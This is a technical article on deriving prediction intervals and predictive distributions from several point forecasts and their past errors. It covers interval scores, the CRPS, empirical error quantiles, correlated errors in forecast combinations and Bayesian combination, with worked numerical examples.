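# Prediction intervals from several point forecasts when only the forecasts and their past errors are known

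## Several point forecasts, their past errors and nothing else

A point forecast is a single number for an uncertain quantity, such as 2.1 per cent for next year's economic growth. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 90 per cent. A predictive distribution gives probabilities for all possible outcomes, so any interval can be read from it. Statisticians have long argued that forecasts should be distributions, but markets, reporting rules and habit keep single numbers in wide use. Someone who has to set a reserve or order stock based on a single number needs to know how far off it could be.

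In this version of the problem, a user receives point forecasts of the same quantity from several sources, such as models, firms, experts or members of a survey panel. The user later learns the actual value but does not know how any source produced its forecast.

Write K for the number of forecasters. For occasion t, forecaster k issues f(t,k) before anyone knows the outcome y(t), and the error is

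e(t,k) = y(t) − f(t,k)

so a positive error means that the outcome came in above the forecast. After n occasions the user holds n × K forecasts and n outcomes. The forecasts for occasion n+1 then arrive, and the user wants two numbers, l and u, that will enclose y(n+1) with probability 1 − α. The symbol α is the miss rate, 0.1 for a 90 per cent interval. All the forecasts in one such record should share a lead time, because errors made a day ahead and errors made a month ahead are different populations.

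Many users first combine the K forecasts into one, usually a weighted sum with weights w(1), …, w(K); the plain mean gives each forecast the weight 1/K. If the weights add up to one, the error of the combined forecast is the same weighted sum of the individual errors, so the user can compute its past errors from the individual ones. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of work on choosing the weights, and also takes the individual forecasts as given.

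### What the user cannot see

Much is hidden, including each forecaster's model (if there is one), its inputs, its training data, and its information set, meaning everything the forecaster knew when issuing the forecast. Two forecasters may be using the same press release. Wang and colleagues observe that component forecasts usually rely on overlapping information and similar methods, which is why their errors seldom cancel as much as one would like.

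This rules out the textbook interval. In a linear regression, for example, the variance of the forecast error for a new case with inputs x is

σ² × (1 + xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and X is the matrix of inputs that the modeller used for fitting. The user has neither X nor x, and cannot check that the model was linear in the first place. For an expert's judgement there is no X at all. Methods that avoid formulas often need access too. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Forecasts*, divide uncertainty methods into model-intrinsic ones, which build the uncertainty into the forecasting model, and model-agnostic ones, which work with any model. Even some of the second group require someone to refit the model many times. What remains is post-processing: turning issued forecasts into an interval or distribution without touching the models, whether directly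 from past errors, by regression on the forecasts or by conformal prediction.

The past errors come from forecasts made before the outcomes were known. This gives the user an advantage over the many modellers who estimate uncertainty from a model's fit to its own training data, because that estimate is usually too small.

This situation is common in economics, where banks and institutes each send a survey one number for growth or unemployment. A quarterly survey gives four outcomes a year, so eighty errors per forecaster take twenty years to collect, and panel members join and leave during that time.

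Energy companies buy forecasts from outside suppliers and have much longer records. Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts*, consider a decision maker who has forecasts from several sources, some of them third parties, and no influence over how they are produced. They test their method on the German day-ahead electricity market, with 25 forecasters and a calibration window (the period of past forecasts and outcomes from which the method learns) of 364 days. They treat each hour of the day separately, so the method has 9,100 past forecasts and 364 outcomes for each hour. The 25 forecasters are neural networks of identical design that differ only through chance in training, so rival commercial suppliers would presumably differ more.

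A newer case is the time-series foundation model, a large network trained in advance on many series that can forecast a new one with little or no further training. Some companies offer these models through an interface, where the customer sends a history and gets forecasts back. In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) surveyed the published models and found that two-thirds produce only point forecasts or the parameters of an assumed distribution. The user can quickly build a record of past errors by asking for forecasts of dates already past. But if the training data covered those dates, the answers are not real forecasts, and their errors will look smaller than those of future forecasts.

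### Which number a point forecast is

Two forecasters with identical beliefs can issue different numbers because the best single number depends on how errors are penalized. It is the mean of the forecaster's distribution under squared error and the median under absolute error. Perez-Diaz and colleagues make the same point about models, whose output is typically a mean or a median, depending on the error measure used in training. Users are seldom told which quantity a human forecaster is reporting. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who noted that forecasters are "simply asked to 'predict' the outcome" and may respond with a mean, a median or some other quantile.

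Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. On each day t, the price had a known mean of σ(t)² but a median of only 0.455 σ(t)², because its distribution has a long upper tail. Three forecasters predicted the price each day. The "statistician" knew the process and issued the true mean, the "optimist" always forecast 5, and the "pessimist" always forecast 0.05.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Mean relative error |
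|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

Relative error here is the absolute error divided by the forecast. The pessimist, who knows nothing, narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error, and the optimist wins on relative error. The statistician loses only because she reports the mean, which is not the forecast that minimizes either expected error. When Gneiting had her report the median instead, her absolute error fell to 0.86.

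The mismatch does less harm to an interval than to a ranking. If a forecaster always issues the median of a skewed quantity, its errors will average above zero. The user cannot tell whether this offset comes from bias or from the choice of median, but the record of signed errors contains it either way. A constant correction works less well when the offset varies. In Gneiting's simulation the distance between mean and median is 0.545 σ(t)², so a constant correction learned from the whole record would be too large on quiet days and too small on volatile ones.

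### Coverage and the assumptions behind it

Marginal coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval across all situations, and conditional coverage is the share within one kind of situation. If an interval contains the outcome 97.5 per cent of the time on calm days and 60 per cent of the time on turbulent ones, and one day in five is turbulent, its marginal coverage is exactly 90 per cent. A user who needs the interval mostly on turbulent days gets coverage well below 90 per cent, which the marginal figure does not show.

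Misses can also fall mostly on one side of the interval. Lipiecki and Uniejewski therefore report both the difference between actual and stated coverage and what they call tail bias, the share of outcomes above the interval minus the share below it. If a 90 per cent interval contains exactly 90 per cent of outcomes and all the others fall above it, its coverage is correct but its tail bias is 10 percentage points. Its ends are then wrong as estimates of the 5 and 95 per cent quantiles, because no outcomes fall below the lower end and 10 per cent fall above the upper end, when each share should be 5 per cent.

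Inferring coverage of the next outcome from past coverage requires an assumption that connects the two. A common one is exchangeability, which means that reordering the observations would not change their joint probability. If the past n errors and the next one are exchangeable, and no two are equal, the next error is equally likely to take any of the n+1 places when all of them are sorted by size. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. They remain exchangeable if they all share one unknown, permanent offset, although they are then no longer independent.

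Stationarity is weaker than exchangeability. It requires that the joint distribution of any stretch of observations stays the same when the stretch is shifted in time. In a stationary series, large errors may still tend to follow large errors, in which case the order of the observations matters and exchangeability fails. Forecast errors often violate both conditions. Besher and colleagues warn that fixed-width intervals, which assume stationary errors of constant variance, can be severely miscalibrated on time-ordered data, especially several steps ahead. They also stress that the standard conformal guarantee assumes exchangeability and applies only to marginal coverage.

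### Scoring an interval

A forecaster can achieve 95 per cent coverage without conveying anything by issuing an infinitely wide interval on nineteen occasions out of twenty and a tiny interval around an impossible value on the twentieth. Intervals must therefore also be judged on sharpness, which is how narrow they are. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, state the goal as the greatest sharpness subject to calibration, the statistical agreement between the distributions issued and the outcomes observed. A single score can combine sharpness and calibration. The useful scores are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by issuing the distribution, or the quantiles, that he or she believes. Gneiting and Raftery write their scores as rewards, but most recent work treats scores as penalties, according to *Proper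 scoring rules for estimation* (2025). The formulas below follow the recent convention, so lower is better.

The building block is the pinball loss. For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ (the value that the outcome stays below with probability τ) it is

L(τ; q, y) = τ × (y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y < q.

At τ = 0.95, the loss is 9.5 for an outcome 10 units above q and 0.5 for an outcome 10 units below. Raising q slightly increases the loss at rate 1 − τ if the outcome lies below q, which has probability F(q), and reduces it at rate τ otherwise. The expected loss therefore changes at rate (1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ, which is zero exactly where F(q) = τ, so the true quantile minimises it. Anyone copying the formula from print should check its sign, because one version in Lipiecki and Uniejewski and the one in Perez-Diaz and colleagues give a negative loss for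 every miss.

An interval is a pair of quantiles, at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2. Adding their pinball losses and multiplying by 2/α gives the interval score:

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y) if y < l, or + (2/α) × (y − u) if y > u,

with no second term when the outcome lies inside. A 90 per cent interval from 10 to 20 scores 10 if it contains the outcome. If the outcome is 23, the score is 10 + 20 × 3 = 70. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) sets out the link to the quantile losses. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) recommends the score over simple coverage measures because it also penalises excess width, and describes it as strictly proper, meaning that only the true answer attains the best expected score. That holds for the two endpoints. Two distributions that share those endpoints and differ everywhere else receive the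 same score.

Gneiting and Raftery ran an experiment in which coverage cannot distinguish good intervals from bad ones. They simulated a series whose next value, given the current value X, is normal with mean X/2 and standard deviation |1 + X/2|, so the uncertainty changes from step to step. They issued 100,000 intervals of each of three types, all at the 95 per cent level. The first type used the quantiles of the true distribution given X. The second was a fixed range taken from the long-run distribution of the series. The third had the smallest average width compatible with 95 per cent coverage.

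| Interval | Coverage | Mean width | Mean interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quantiles given X | 95.01% | 4.00 | 4.8 |
| Fixed range | 95.08% | 5.45 | 8.0 |
| Smallest average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 5.3 |

The printed scores are double what the formula gives, so the scores here are half the printed ones. Coverage is the same to within a tenth of a percentage point. Width alone would favour the last type, but its interval shrinks to a single point when the standard deviation reaches 7.36, which is when the outcome is hardest to predict. The interval score ranks the true quantiles first.

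For a full predictive distribution F, the usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

where 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. It is also twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels τ between 0 and 1. A third form is the easiest to compute. If X and X′ are independent draws from F, then

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

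If a distribution puts half its probability on 48 and half on 52, and the outcome is 50, the first term is 2, the second is 1, and the score is 1. For a point forecast the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error, so the score is in the units of the outcome and a user can compare a distribution directly with the point forecast it came from. The CRPS also works for a distribution made of a finite list of past errors. The logarithmic score, the other standard choice, does not, because such a distribution has no density. People usually approximate the CRPS from a grid of quantiles, and many, including Lipiecki and Uniejewski, leave out the factor of two, so their figures are half those from the full formula.

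Scores are comparable only over the same occasions, because every method scores better in a calm year. Whether a score is proper also matters in practice. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure from five runs of a weather model, centred a normal distribution on the mean of the five, and set its standard deviation to r times the standard deviation of the five. They then found the value of r that optimised each of several scores. It was between 1.62 and 2.41 for four proper scores, including the CRPS, but 0.05 and 0.02 for two intuitively appealing improper scores. Using values that small amounts to claiming near certainty.

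### Two small data sets

Two invented examples are enough to work the main methods by hand.

Example A has four forecasters. Each forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 4, and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Example B has a combined forecast of 50 for the next outcome and a record of 19 past errors of that combined forecast, listed here from lowest to highest:

−6, −5, −4, −3, −3, −2, −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 9.

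The −6 comes from an occasion when the outcome was six units below the combined forecast, and the 9 from one when it was nine units above.

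## Intervals from the past errors of the combined forecast

The oldest method treats the combination as a single forecaster and looks at how far off it has been in the past. It has four steps:

1. For each past occasion, combine the K forecasts into one number, using the rule that will also produce the new combined forecast.
2. Subtract that number from the outcome to get the combination's error on that occasion.
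3. Sort these errors and find their quantiles at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2.
4. Add the two quantiles to the combined forecast for the next occasion.

Write c for the new combined forecast and Q(p) for the quantile of the past errors at level p. The interval runs from

l = c + Q(α/2) to u = c + Q(1 − α/2).

In Example B, the combined forecast c is 50 and there are 19 past errors. An 80 per cent interval runs from c plus the 0.1 quantile of these errors to c plus their 0.9 quantile. *Empirical prediction intervals revisited* (Lee and Scholtes, 2013) takes the p-quantile of n errors to be the error in place ⌊np⌋ + 1 of the sorted list, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Here those are places ⌊1.9⌋ + 1 = 2 and ⌊17.1⌋ + 1 = 18, which hold the errors −5 and 5, so the interval is [45, 55]. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues, 2026) uses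 a different definition, which interpolates between neighbouring errors and gives [45.8, 54.2], an interval 16 per cent narrower. The difference shrinks as the number of past errors grows, and conformal prediction removes the ambiguity with an exact finite-sample rule. For a full predictive distribution, the user can give probability 1/19 to each of the 19 values 50 + e, where e is a past error.

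The errors must be those of the combination itself. Averaging the forecasts partly cancels their individual errors, so the quantiles of one forecaster's errors, or the average of all the forecasters' quantiles, would usually give too wide an interval. The combination's past errors already reflect this cancelling, so the user does not have to estimate correlations. The same reasoning applies to any sum. *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* (2025) applies the method to published forecasts of electricity demand and of solar and wind output. It constructs separate quantile forecasts for demand minus renewable output instead of adding up the quantiles of the three components.

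A variant assumes that the errors are normal. If m is the mean of the past errors and s their standard deviation, the interval is

c + m ± z × s,

with z = 1.28 for 80 per cent and 1.96 for 95 per cent. In Example B, m is 0.05 and s is 3.63, so the 80 per cent interval is [45.4, 54.7], close to the one from the sorted errors. At 95 per cent the two part company. The normal version gives [42.9, 57.2], while the sorted errors give their full range, [44, 59], which reaches further up because the largest error was 9. Suppose that a typing mistake turned this 9 into 90. The 80 per cent interval from the sorted errors would not move at all, whereas the normal one would become [28.2, 80.5].

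### Williams and Goodman, and historical simulation

Williams and Goodman proposed the method in 1971. They went through a time series, made a forecast from each point using only the data up to that point, and collected the errors. Gardner (1988) wrote in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts* that the procedure was so tedious that nobody seemed to have reported using it since. The tedious part was refitting the model at every step. Someone who only receives forecasts doesn't have to do this, because the forecasters did that work when they made the forecasts.

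Gardner computed prediction intervals by multiplying the standard deviation of a model's errors on its own fitting data by a factor from Chebyshev's inequality. The inequality says that, for any distribution with a finite variance, at most 1/ε² of the probability lies more than ε standard deviations from the mean. For a 95 per cent interval, the factor is 4.47, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution. On 111 series from the M-competition, a large forecasting contest, the Chebyshev intervals contained 95.8 per cent of later outcomes and the normal intervals 79.1 per cent. Much of the extra width compensated for fitted errors being smaller than forecast errors, and a user with real forecast errors does not need that part. In Example B the Chebyshev interval would run from 34 to 66, more than twice the full range of the record.

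In finance the same idea is called historical simulation. Zaborowski and colleagues trace the term to the early 1990s and to value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small stated share of days. A bank works out what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the last N days, gives each day the weight 1/N and reads off a low quantile. *Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models Using Historical Data* (Hendricks, 1996) tested several value-at-risk methods on simulated portfolios and found them accurate at the 95 per cent level but prone to understate risk at 99 per cent. Equal weights also make the method slow to respond to drift. With 250 days of data the 1 per cent level is the third-worst return, so the crash of October 1987 hardly changed it, as *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation* (Pritsker, 2001) showed. Energy forecasters have since adopted the method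 and its name. *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (2023), for instance, uses it on an ensemble of five point forecasts of electricity prices.

### Why the forecaster may be wrong

Lee and Scholtes worked out when the method is valid. The forecast can be almost any function g of the last w observations, including an expert's judgement. They assume that the series is stationary and ergodic. Ergodic means that averages over one long stretch of the series approach the true averages, so a single history is enough to estimate them. If g and w stay fixed, the forecast errors are also stationary and ergodic.

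Their main theorem is that, as the record grows, each sample quantile of the errors converges to the true quantile, provided that the error distribution is smooth near that quantile and has a positive, finite density there. The interval's coverage therefore approaches the stated level. The same result holds for the normal variant if the errors are normal. Neither theorem assumes that g forecasts well.

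Suppose the outcome is μ + u, where u is unavoidable noise with mean 0 and variance σ², and the forecast is μ + b, where b is the forecaster's own mistake, unrelated to u, with mean β and variance ω². The error, outcome minus forecast, is then u − b, with mean −β and variance σ² + ω². Adding the quantiles of the past errors to the next forecast therefore moves the interval by −β, which cancels the bias, but the varying part of the mistake widens the interval. With σ = 3, β = 2 and ω = 4, the errors have mean −2 and standard deviation 5, and the 80 per cent normal interval is the forecast minus 2, plus or minus 6.4. A perfect forecaster, with b = 0, would need only plus or minus 3.8.

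This coverage is marginal. Lee and Scholtes can show correct conditional coverage only if the forecaster uses the right predictors in the right way and the spread of the errors does not vary with the circumstances. In Gneiting and Raftery's simulated series, the standard deviation changes, so a fixed set of error quantiles would not give correct conditional coverage even if the forecaster always issued the right mean.

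The fixed-window condition rules out models that refit on all the data to date. Their estimation errors shrink over time, so their early errors overstate the later ones and the error series is not stationary. A user cannot tell whether a supplier refits this way or has recently changed its model. The combination must also meet the condition, which rules out weights estimated on an ever longer history. Constant weights, and weights that the user re-estimates on a rolling window of fixed length, meet it whenever the individual forecasts do.

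Lee and Scholtes also show how fast the sample quantile settles down. With n errors its standard error is about

ν / (f(Q) × √n),

where f(Q) is the density of the errors at the quantile and ν measures how much the share of errors below it fluctuates from sample to sample. For independent errors ν is √(p(1 − p)). The density is small in the tails, so extreme quantiles are harder to estimate. With 100 independent normal errors of standard deviation σ, the standard error is 0.17σ for the 10 per cent quantile and 0.27σ for the 2.5 per cent quantile. Someone who knew that the errors were normal and used the mean and standard deviation would get 0.13σ and 0.17σ. For the 19 errors of Example B, the same formula puts a standard error of about 1.4 on each end of [45, 55].

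### How many errors it takes

To test the theory in samples of ordinary size, Lee and Scholtes simulated series of 120 observations. They refitted a forecasting model on a moving window of 30 observations, which left between 81 and 90 errors depending on the lead time. They then built three 80 per cent intervals, one from the model's own variance formula, one from the normal variant and one from the sorted errors. They did this for 1,000 series and checked each interval against 1,000 simulated futures.

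| Forecasting model and series | Steps ahead | Model's formula | Normal variant | Sorted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right model, normal noise | 1 | 78.7% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Right model, skewed (exponential) noise | 1 | 89.1% | 86.7% | 78.1% |
| Right model plus a constant bias | 1 | 59.5% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| Right model, normal noise | 10 | 74.0% | 73.6% | 73.0% |
| Random-walk forecast of a stationary series | 10 | 91.6% | 76.8% | 76.3% |
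| Stationary model's forecast of a random walk | 10 | 67.5% | 72.8% | 71.2% |

The bias in the third row, which equals one standard deviation of the noise, lowers the formula's coverage to 59.5 per cent and hardly affects the other two methods, as the theory predicts. Sorted errors are also the only method that skewed noise does not affect. But their coverage never reaches 80 per cent in this table, and ten steps ahead it is seven points short even with the right model. The theorem does not apply to the last row, because a random walk is not stationary. Lee and Scholtes advise differencing or deseasonalising such data first, which a user can do with the outcomes and forecasts but not inside somebody else's model.

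They conclude that lead times of up to ten steps need at least 120 observations. The first 30 of these went into the first forecast, so someone who already holds issued forecasts needs only 80 to 90 past errors, which accumulate within months in a daily market.

Lee and Scholtes also tested these intervals on actual data, using the real exchange rates of nine currencies against the dollar. Economists disagree about whether real exchange rates drift without limit or return to an equilibrium, and the two views imply very different variance formulas. One month ahead, 80 per cent intervals from sorted errors contained between 76 and 84 per cent of outcomes, and intervals from the model's formula did about as well. Further ahead, the coverage of the formula's intervals depended heavily on which view the forecaster had adopted, while the coverage of the error-based intervals did not. Intervals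 that used the quantiles of past exchange rates instead of the forecast contained only 38 to 68 per cent of outcomes.

### Weights and width from the same errors

Lee and Scholtes considered a single forecaster. With several, the user often estimates the combining weights from the same record used to compute the error quantiles. Those weights are chosen to make the combined forecast's errors small on that record, so its future errors will be larger.

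If the user fits 10 weights to 40 occasions by least squares, the fitted errors have on average 1 − 10/40 = 0.75 times the variance of the true noise. New errors have about 1 + 10/40 = 1.25 times the noise variance, because the weights contain estimation error. The standard deviation of the fitted errors is therefore too small by a factor of √(0.75/1.25) = 0.77, and a nominal 80 per cent interval covers roughly 68 per cent if the errors are normal. The remedy is to compute the weights for each past occasion from earlier occasions only, and keep the error that combination would have made. The earliest occasions then provide no errors, because they are needed to fit the first weights. Equal weights avoid the problem because they are not estimated. The problem returns if the user tries a dozen weighting schemes and keeps the one with the smallest past errors, even if each scheme's errors were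 computed with weights from earlier occasions only.

Barrow and Kourentzes (2016), in *Distributions of forecasting errors of forecast combinations*, report a combined forecast whose errors were larger on new data than on the data used to fit its weights. They combined six statistical forecasts in thirteen ways for each of 229 household and personal care products from a British manufacturer, using the first 104 weeks of sales for fitting and the last 69 for testing. A scheme with fitted weights between 0 and 1 had the smallest root mean squared error of all on the fitting weeks, 0.646 in scaled units, but its error one week ahead on the test weeks was 0.854. The median of the six forecasts, which needs no weights, had errors of 0.668 on the fitting weeks and 0.661 one week ahead on the test weeks. Barrow and Kourentzes attribute the weighted scheme's larger test error to overfitting, but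 this is probably not the only cause, because one of the six forecasts made a few enormous errors one week ahead, which a median ignores. Three weeks ahead, the weighted scheme's error was 0.680 and the median's was 0.669.

The study mainly concerned safety stock, the extra inventory a firm holds in case demand exceeds the forecast. Safety stock corresponds to the upper end of a one-sided interval, and the usual formula multiplies the standard deviation of the errors by a factor from the normal distribution. Fewer than half of the products had errors that passed a test for normality, although combined forecasts did somewhat better than single ones. For the mean of the six forecasts and a 95 per cent service level, the formula gave a safety stock of 1.00 units. The sorted errors gave 1.13 on the fitting weeks and 1.16 on the test weeks, so the formula was about 14 per cent short, while the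 sorted errors from the fitting weeks were less than 3 per cent short. Errors were also more similar across the two periods for combinations than for single forecasts. For an autoregressive model, which predicts sales from their own recent values, the sorted errors gave 1.15 on the fitting weeks and 1.26 on the test weeks.

### Separate errors for each horizon

Inventory planners often multiply the one-step standard deviation by √L for a lead time of L periods instead of keeping a separate record for each horizon. The rule is meant for total demand over the L periods, and it holds if the errors are uncorrelated and have constant variance. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the total over four weeks is 3.2 times that of a single week instead of twice. For a forecast of one particular week, the rule can give too large a standard deviation. In Barrow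 and Kourentzes's data, the error of the median forecast was only 4 per cent larger five weeks ahead than one week ahead. Zaborowski and colleagues rescale one-step errors with the forecasting model's own standard deviation for each horizon, which a user who cannot see the model does not have.

Separate error records for each horizon can be short and erratic, and the estimated spread may even shrink from one horizon to the next by chance. In *Investigating improvements in the accuracy of prediction intervals for combinations of forecasts* (1999), Taylor and Bunn proposed pooling the horizons by regressing the error quantiles on lead time, which makes each quantile a smooth function of lead time estimated from all horizons. They noted that a theoretical variance is hard to derive for a combination because nobody identifies a model that generated the data. They compared their method with theoretical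 formulas and the plain empirical method on simulated data from five processes, combining forecasts by simple averaging, minimum-variance weights and regression. Their method did best for the simple average, which is the most commonly used combination, and also when the outcome was not normally distributed. The quantile regression used in-sample errors rather than real forecast errors.

### Overlapping errors

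Forecasts made every month for twelve months ahead cover periods that largely overlap. A recession that starts in June causes errors in the forecasts made the previous January, February, March and so on, so a year of large errors may come from a single surprise. Lee and Scholtes point out that this serial correlation in the errors does not stop the quantiles from converging. It makes ν larger, however, so convergence takes longer.

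Suppose that each twelve-month error is the sum of twelve independent monthly surprises. Two errors made j months apart then have a correlation of 1 − j/12, and the average of n such errors is about as uncertain as the average of n/12 independent ones. Ten years of monthly forecasts therefore amount to about ten independent errors. The overlap reduces the precision of quantiles a little less than that of the average, but the order of magnitude is the same. Using only every twelfth error would remove the overlap but discard some useful information, so it is better to keep all the errors and judge the interval's reliability by the number of non-overlapping twelve-month periods.

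### Economic forecasts for a fixed year

An economic institute may forecast growth for the current calendar year in April and again in July, so its forecasts overlap and the horizon shrinks each time. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (Krüger and Plett, 2024) uses 1,307 such forecasts of German growth, made by ten institutions for the years 1991 to 2022. Measured to the day, they have 525 different horizons between 0 and 104 weeks, or only about 2.5 errors per horizon. For the United States, the paper uses a combined forecast, the average point forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, with 320 forecasts each for growth and inflation at eight horizons. The German errors come from individual institutions, which Krüger and Plett treat as interchangeable, so the resulting interval is for an institution drawn at random.

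They model the error quantiles as functions of the horizon h in three ways. The strictest assumes normal errors with a standard deviation of

σ(h) = θ₁ / (1 + exp(−(h − θ₂)/θ₃)),

an S-shaped curve that levels off at θ₁ for distant horizons and reaches half that value at h = θ₂. The next, which they call the decomposition approach, assumes that positive and negative errors are equally likely and that absolute errors tend to grow with h, but leaves the shape of the distribution open. The most flexible allows skewed errors and requires only that the expected value of any increasing convex function of the error does not fall as h grows. They also average the quantiles from all three.

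Before using real data, they tested these methods on a simulated economy, where the true quantiles are known. The results show the size of the overlap problem. With 500 errors from 30 years, the normal method's average interval score was 0.13 above that of the true quantiles. Doubling the number of errors from the same 30 years reduced the gap only to 0.12, whereas spreading 500 errors over 60 years reduced it to 0.07.

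On the German data, the normal method's 80 per cent intervals contained 79.1 per cent of outcomes. The normal method also had the best score, 5.81, while the flexible method had the worst, 6.35. In mid-September, the decomposition method puts ±0.34 percentage points around a growth forecast for the current year and ±2.01 around one for the next year, though news reports often print the two forecasts side by side.

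The American survey also asks forecasters how likely the outcome is to fall in each of several ranges, so Krüger and Plett could compare the forecasters' past errors with their stated uncertainty. They averaged the forecasters' distributions and took 80 per cent intervals from the average.

| 80% interval | Growth: coverage | Growth: mean width | Growth: score | Inflation: coverage | Inflation: mean width | Inflation: score |
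|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal errors | 76.6% | 2.30 | 4.11 | 78.4% | 1.30 | 2.65 |
| Decomposition | 79.1% | 2.38 | 4.06 | 78.8% | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Flexible | 75.3% | 2.08 | 4.10 | 72.2% | 1.13 | 2.77 |
| Average of the three | 76.9% | 2.26 | 4.07 | 78.4% | 1.25 | 2.66 |
| Survey members' own distributions | 85.9% | 2.97 | 4.48 | 85.9% | 2.25 | 3.35 |

The members' intervals are too wide, most of all for inflation, so they contain more than 80 per cent of outcomes, and every error-based method scores better. The advantage is mainly at short horizons. In separate tests at each horizon, the average of the three methods was significantly better at the three shortest horizons for growth and at four of the five shortest for inflation. The other differences were not significant, and some other versions of the test gave weaker evidence for growth. Part of the excess width comes from averaging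 distributions, but averaging the members' quantiles instead gave narrower intervals with lower coverage and much the same scores.

Krüger and Plett predicted each year from the errors of all other years, including later ones, because 42 years is too short a record to split. This gives the error-based methods an advantage in the comparison, since a survey member writing in 1990 did not have the errors of 2010. A user who had started in 1990 with five years of errors would have done worse than the results in the table.

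Error-based intervals also have nearly the same width at a given horizon in every year. During the pandemic, growth forecasts for 2020 made before mid-March missed by far more than the intervals allowed, and some made in the middle of the year were much too pessimistic. The survey members did react to the pandemic, and their average distribution in August 2020 for growth in 2021 implied an 80 per cent interval more than 15 percentage points wide.

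## How correlated errors and disagreement bear on the width

An interval based on the combination's own past errors doesn't require estimating the correlations between individual errors, but some users don't have a record of the combination's errors. The panel's members may have changed, or a supplier may publish only each forecaster's typical error. These users can calculate the combination's error variance from individual variances and correlations, or use the disagreement among today's forecasts as a measure of uncertainty. Either way, the width depends heavily on the error that all the forecasters share, which is easy to leave out.

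### The error variance of a combination

The covariance of two forecasters' errors is their correlation multiplied by their two standard deviations. Let S be the K × K matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance between the errors of forecasters i and j, with the variances on the diagonal. For weights that add up to one, the variance of the combination's error is

wᵀSw = Σᵢ Σⱼ w(i) w(j) S(i,j).

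In Example A, the four diagonal entries of S are 16 and the other twelve are 0.5 × 4 × 4 = 8. The plain mean gives every entry the weight 1/16, so its error variance is (4 × 16 + 12 × 8)/16 = 10, and its standard deviation is 3.16. Assuming independent errors omits the covariances, which contribute more than half of that variance, and gives 64/16 = 4, a standard deviation of 2. The 95 per cent interval is then ±3.9 instead of ±6.2, and if the errors are normal it contains the outcome only 78 per cent of the time.

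SAS's *Forecast Combination Models*, a documentation page for the company's forecasting software, also describes limits for a combined forecast that are calculated as if the component errors were independent. It warns that positive correlation may make these limits too narrow.

When all forecasters have error variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the mean simplifies to

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

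Only the second term vanishes as K grows, so in Example A, adding forecasters of the same kind could not bring the standard deviation below √8 ≈ 2.83.

With fixed weights and a complete record, the user can compute the combination's average squared error directly, without S. If the user estimates each entry of S by averaging the products of two forecasters' errors over the n past occasions, wᵀSw exactly equals that average squared error. S is useful when forecasters come and go, because the user can estimate each covariance from the occasions that the two forecasters share. It is also useful when the user wants the weights to depend on the correlations.

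### From covariances to a predictive distribution

*Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (Winkler, 1981) derives a full distribution for the outcome from the covariance matrix of the forecast errors. The argument also applies to point forecasts.

1. Assume that the K errors are jointly normal with mean zero and covariance matrix S. A user who knows of a constant bias subtracts it first.
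2. Assume that, before seeing the forecasts, the user has no view about the outcome y, so all values are equally plausible.
3. Let f be the column of K forecasts and u a column of K ones. By Bayes' rule, the density of y given the forecasts is proportional to exp(−½ (f − yu)ᵀS⁻¹(f − yu)).
4. Collect the terms in y. The result is a normal distribution with

mean m = uᵀS⁻¹f / uᵀS⁻¹u and variance 1 / uᵀS⁻¹u.

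The mean is a weighted average of the forecasts. The weights, S⁻¹u / uᵀS⁻¹u, give the smallest wᵀSw among all weights that add up to one. In Example A the forecasters are interchangeable, so the weights are equal and the variance is 10. For forecasts of 48, 50, 52 and 54, the distribution has mean 51 and standard deviation 3.16, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 44.8 to 57.2. If all four forecasters had said 51, the interval would be the same, because when S is known the forecasts affect the interval's position but not its width.

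In practice the user estimates S, and the normal distribution is then too narrow. Geisser (1965), in *A Bayes Approach for Combining Correlated Estimates*, had already shown for a related problem that, when the covariance matrix is unknown, the interval can rest on Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails. Here, with n past occasions, an estimate Ŝ and the usual uninformative prior for a covariance matrix, the outcome has a t distribution with n degrees of freedom, centre m and squared scale

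(1 + q/n) / uᵀŜ⁻¹u, where q = (f − mu)ᵀŜ⁻¹(f − mu).

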